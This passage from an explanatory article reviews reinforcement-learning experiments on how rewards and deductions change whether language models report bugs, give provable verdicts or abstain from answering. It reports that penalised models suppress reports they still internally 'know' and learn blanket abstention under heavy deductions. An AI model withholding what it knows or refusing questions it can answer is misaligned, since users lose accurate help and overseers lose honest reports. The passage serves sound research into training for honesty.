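This is equivalent to the usual reporting threshold. Subtracting *b* from every reward makes silence worth 0, a valid report worth *r* − *b* and an invalid one worth −*b*, so the threshold *c* / (*g* + *c*) becomes *b* / *r*. One of the models started with *p* = 0.735, and *b* was 0.3, so reporting had a higher expected reward than silence only if *r* was above 0.3 / 0.735, or about 0.41.

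The model must also account for the chance that the program has no bug. If it assigns probability *q* to the program having a bug, the expected reward for a report is *q* × *p* × *r*, and reporting is worthwhile when *q* is above 1 / (*pr*/*b*). When the ratio *pr*/*b* is 1.25, the model should report only if *q* is above 80%. The threshold falls to 50% at a ratio of 2 and 33% at a ratio of 3. If the ratio is below 1, the model should never report.

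Bottman and Oblomkov trained two small models, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and Phi-3.5-mini, at several ratios. The AUROC in the table below comes from the two error rates, using the bell-curve formula applied earlier to AWS's results:

| *pr*/*b* | Qwen: buggy programs called buggy | Qwen: correct programs called correct | Qwen: implied AUROC | Phi: buggy programs called buggy | Phi: correct programs called correct | Phi: implied AUROC |
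|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 0.81 | 65% | 74% | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | none | 3% | 100% | none |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 0.87 | 49% | 94% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 0.85 | 66% | 78% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 0.83 | 87% | 52% | 0.80 |

The size of the reward mainly determined how readily the models reported bugs. Between ratios of 0.95 and 3, the Qwen model went from calling every program correct to calling more than half of the correct programs buggy. Its implied AUROC stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 at the ratios where it reported bugs. Both models were somewhat better at telling buggy programs from correct ones after training. However, each row comes from a single run, and practice at the task may have helped as much as the penalty.

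### The early dip and the ceiling

According to the baseline condition, reporting should increase from the start at any ratio above 1. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the Qwen model called buggy instead fell from 66% to 26% after ten training steps and to 0% after 30. It recovered to 39% by step 100, when training ended.

Bottman and Oblomkov explain this dip by the correct programs in the training set. CORRECT is always the better answer for those, so training pushes the model towards it, and the change spills over onto buggy programs. For code, their corrected condition for reporting to increase is

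*p̃* × *r* / *b* > 1 + *κ*, with *κ* = *s* × *W*ₒ / *W*ₜ.

*W*ₜ and *W*ₒ measure how uncertain the model's verdicts are on the buggy and the correct programs, respectively. If the model calls a program buggy with probability *h*, that program adds *h* × (1 − *h*) to the total for its group. This is 0.25 when the two verdicts are equally likely and 0 when the model always gives the same one. The spillover, *s*, is the effect that training on a correct program has on verdicts about buggy ones, relative to the effect of training on another buggy program. *p̃* is the success rate *p*, averaged with more weight on programs with uncertain verdicts.

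At the start of training, the two totals were almost equal and *s* was close to 1, so the right-hand side was near 2. If *s* were exactly 1, training would move all the verdicts together, as though the model had to give the same answer for every program in a set where half were buggy. Answering BUGGY would then earn half of *p* × *r* on average, which is more than *b* only if *pr*/*b* is above 2. As training continues, the model settles on CORRECT for the correct programs, *W*ₒ shrinks and the condition returns to the baseline.

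Training on buggy programs alone removes the dip but creates a worse problem. At the same ratio of 1.25, the Qwen model labelled 92% of buggy programs as buggy after ten steps, but by step 30 it also labelled every correct program as buggy. Zhan and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained on buggy programs with no penalty.

The spillover also works in the other direction. If the reward for finding bugs is large enough, training on buggy programs pushes the model towards BUGGY more strongly than training on correct programs pushes it towards CORRECT. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that this would begin at a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, both models finished training about as accurate on correct programs as they had started. At 3, the Qwen model's accuracy on correct programs fell from 80% to 13% within 40 steps and recovered only to 45%.

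For the Qwen model, with *b* at 0.3, these limits put the useful range for *r* between about 0.41 and 0.9. The range depends on the mix of programs. If only one training program in ten had a bug, then by the same reasoning the dip would end and the excess false alarms would begin near a ratio of 10. The range also depends on the checker. A checker that rejected half of the valid reports, as one with an incomplete answer key can, would halve the ratio.

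### Improving before the reports stop

The ratio can also change because the model gets better at proving its claims. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this with logic puzzles, in which a model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. A verdict that the conclusion doesn't follow needs proof, which the model gives by listing everything that does follow. A verdict that the conclusion follows earns *b* even without a proof.

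One experiment compared two rewards with the same average value at the start of training. One gave *r* for each valid proof, and the other gave *r* at random, at the model's original success rate. With the ratio at 0.95, just below the threshold, all four models trained with the proof-based reward at first gave the provable verdict less often. Their lowest rates ranged from 6% to 48% of the puzzles where that verdict was right, but they then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four models trained with the random reward almost entirely stopped giving that verdict.

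The difference came from skill. Under the real check, the share of valid proofs rose from 77% to about 87%, which lifted the ratio above 1 before the model stopped trying. The lottery gave the model no reason to write better proofs, and its success rate stayed at about 77% even when the ratio was high enough for it to keep trying. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between attempts becoming better and becoming rarer. At a ratio of 0.80, even models trained with the real check stopped trying before their proofs had improved enough.

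Their remedy is to start with a high reward and lower it once the model has improved. On the harder puzzles, they first trained a model with a reward for valid proofs only, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. They then trained it at a value of *r*/*b* that gave a ratio of 0.92 for the original model but 1.07 for the improved one. In three runs, the improved model gave the provable verdict on at least 67% of the relevant puzzles throughout and ended at 78% to 82%. The original model, trained at that lower reward from the start, fell to between 4% and 15% before ending at 20% to 47%. They didn't test this schedule on code.

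A penalty may suppress a model's reports without removing the information behind them, as it did in ten models that had stopped giving the provable verdict. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier to predict the right answer to the easier puzzles from the original model's internal activity. When they applied the same classifier to those ten models, it still separated the two kinds of puzzle with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

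All these results come from models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, trained for no more than 200 steps. The bugs were single artificial changes, and each code experiment ran only once. Bottman and Oblomkov also used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by their spread within a group, and the standard version would move the threshold. Still, the baseline condition held up in one direction. Across two code models, four versions of the puzzles and a test on school mathematics, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model silent.

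Neither Zhan and colleagues nor Bottman and Oblomkov asked their models for the probability that a bug was real, so their experiments can't show whether training changed calibration. To find out, an evaluator would have to collect stated confidence on the same programs before and after training, and compare ECE and AUROC. Damani and colleagues did this for RLCR, but on factual and mathematical questions.

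### Deductions for wrong answers to questions

Experiments on factual questions isolate the effect of a penalty more cleanly, because researchers can change the reward for a wrong answer and keep everything else the same. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards. One gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence.

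The table gives averages over four sets of questions for two of the models they trained. Llama received documents that might contain the answer, and Qwen relied on memory:

| Model | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | abstaining scores −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
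| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | abstaining scores 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | abstaining scores −1 | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | abstaining scores 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

The models almost stopped abstaining when it was penalised as heavily as a mistake, but with no penalty they abstained often and chose fairly well which questions to skip. The Llama model trained to abstain did so on 37% of the questions, and got 44% correct and 19% wrong. If the Llama model that always answered had abstained on the same share of questions at random, about 33% of its responses would have been correct and 30% wrong.

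How a model learns to abstain also matters. Wei and colleagues compared their three-level reward with training on examples, where they changed the answer to "I don't know" for every question the model had failed 256 times. The Qwen model trained on these examples had an error rate of 11.3%, similar to that of the model trained with the reward, but it answered only 9.8% of the questions correctly, about half as many.

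Part of this ability existed before training. When Wei and colleagues sampled many answers from the untrained Llama model and took the most common one, errors fell and abstentions rose as the number of samples grew. The reward may therefore have led the model to use information it already had about its own reliability.

The models still answered too often on the hardest questions, which require combining several facts. All four models trained with the three-level reward scored slightly below zero on these questions, so they would have done better by never answering. The Llama model without documents was right on only 34% of those it answered, when it needed 50% to break even.

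A larger deduction can make a model stop answering altogether. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction for a wrong answer. When the model answered, it was right 70.1% of the time, so answering scores less on average than "I don't know" if the deduction exceeds 0.701 / 0.299, or about 2.3 points.

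| Deduction for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Problems on which the trained model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

Before training, the model abstained on 2% of the problems. At a deduction of 2.9 points it kept answering, much as the puzzle-solvers did, because its accuracy rose past 75% during training. It was also somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems that it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training and on 1% of the others. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, *Honesty over Accuracy* found a similar contrast, with temporary over-abstention under one penalty and abstention on every problem under a harsher one.

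With a deduction of 9.4 points, the model abstained even on the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A model that compared its confidence on each problem with the threshold would have answered most of those, so the heavy deduction had taught the trained model a general habit of abstaining.
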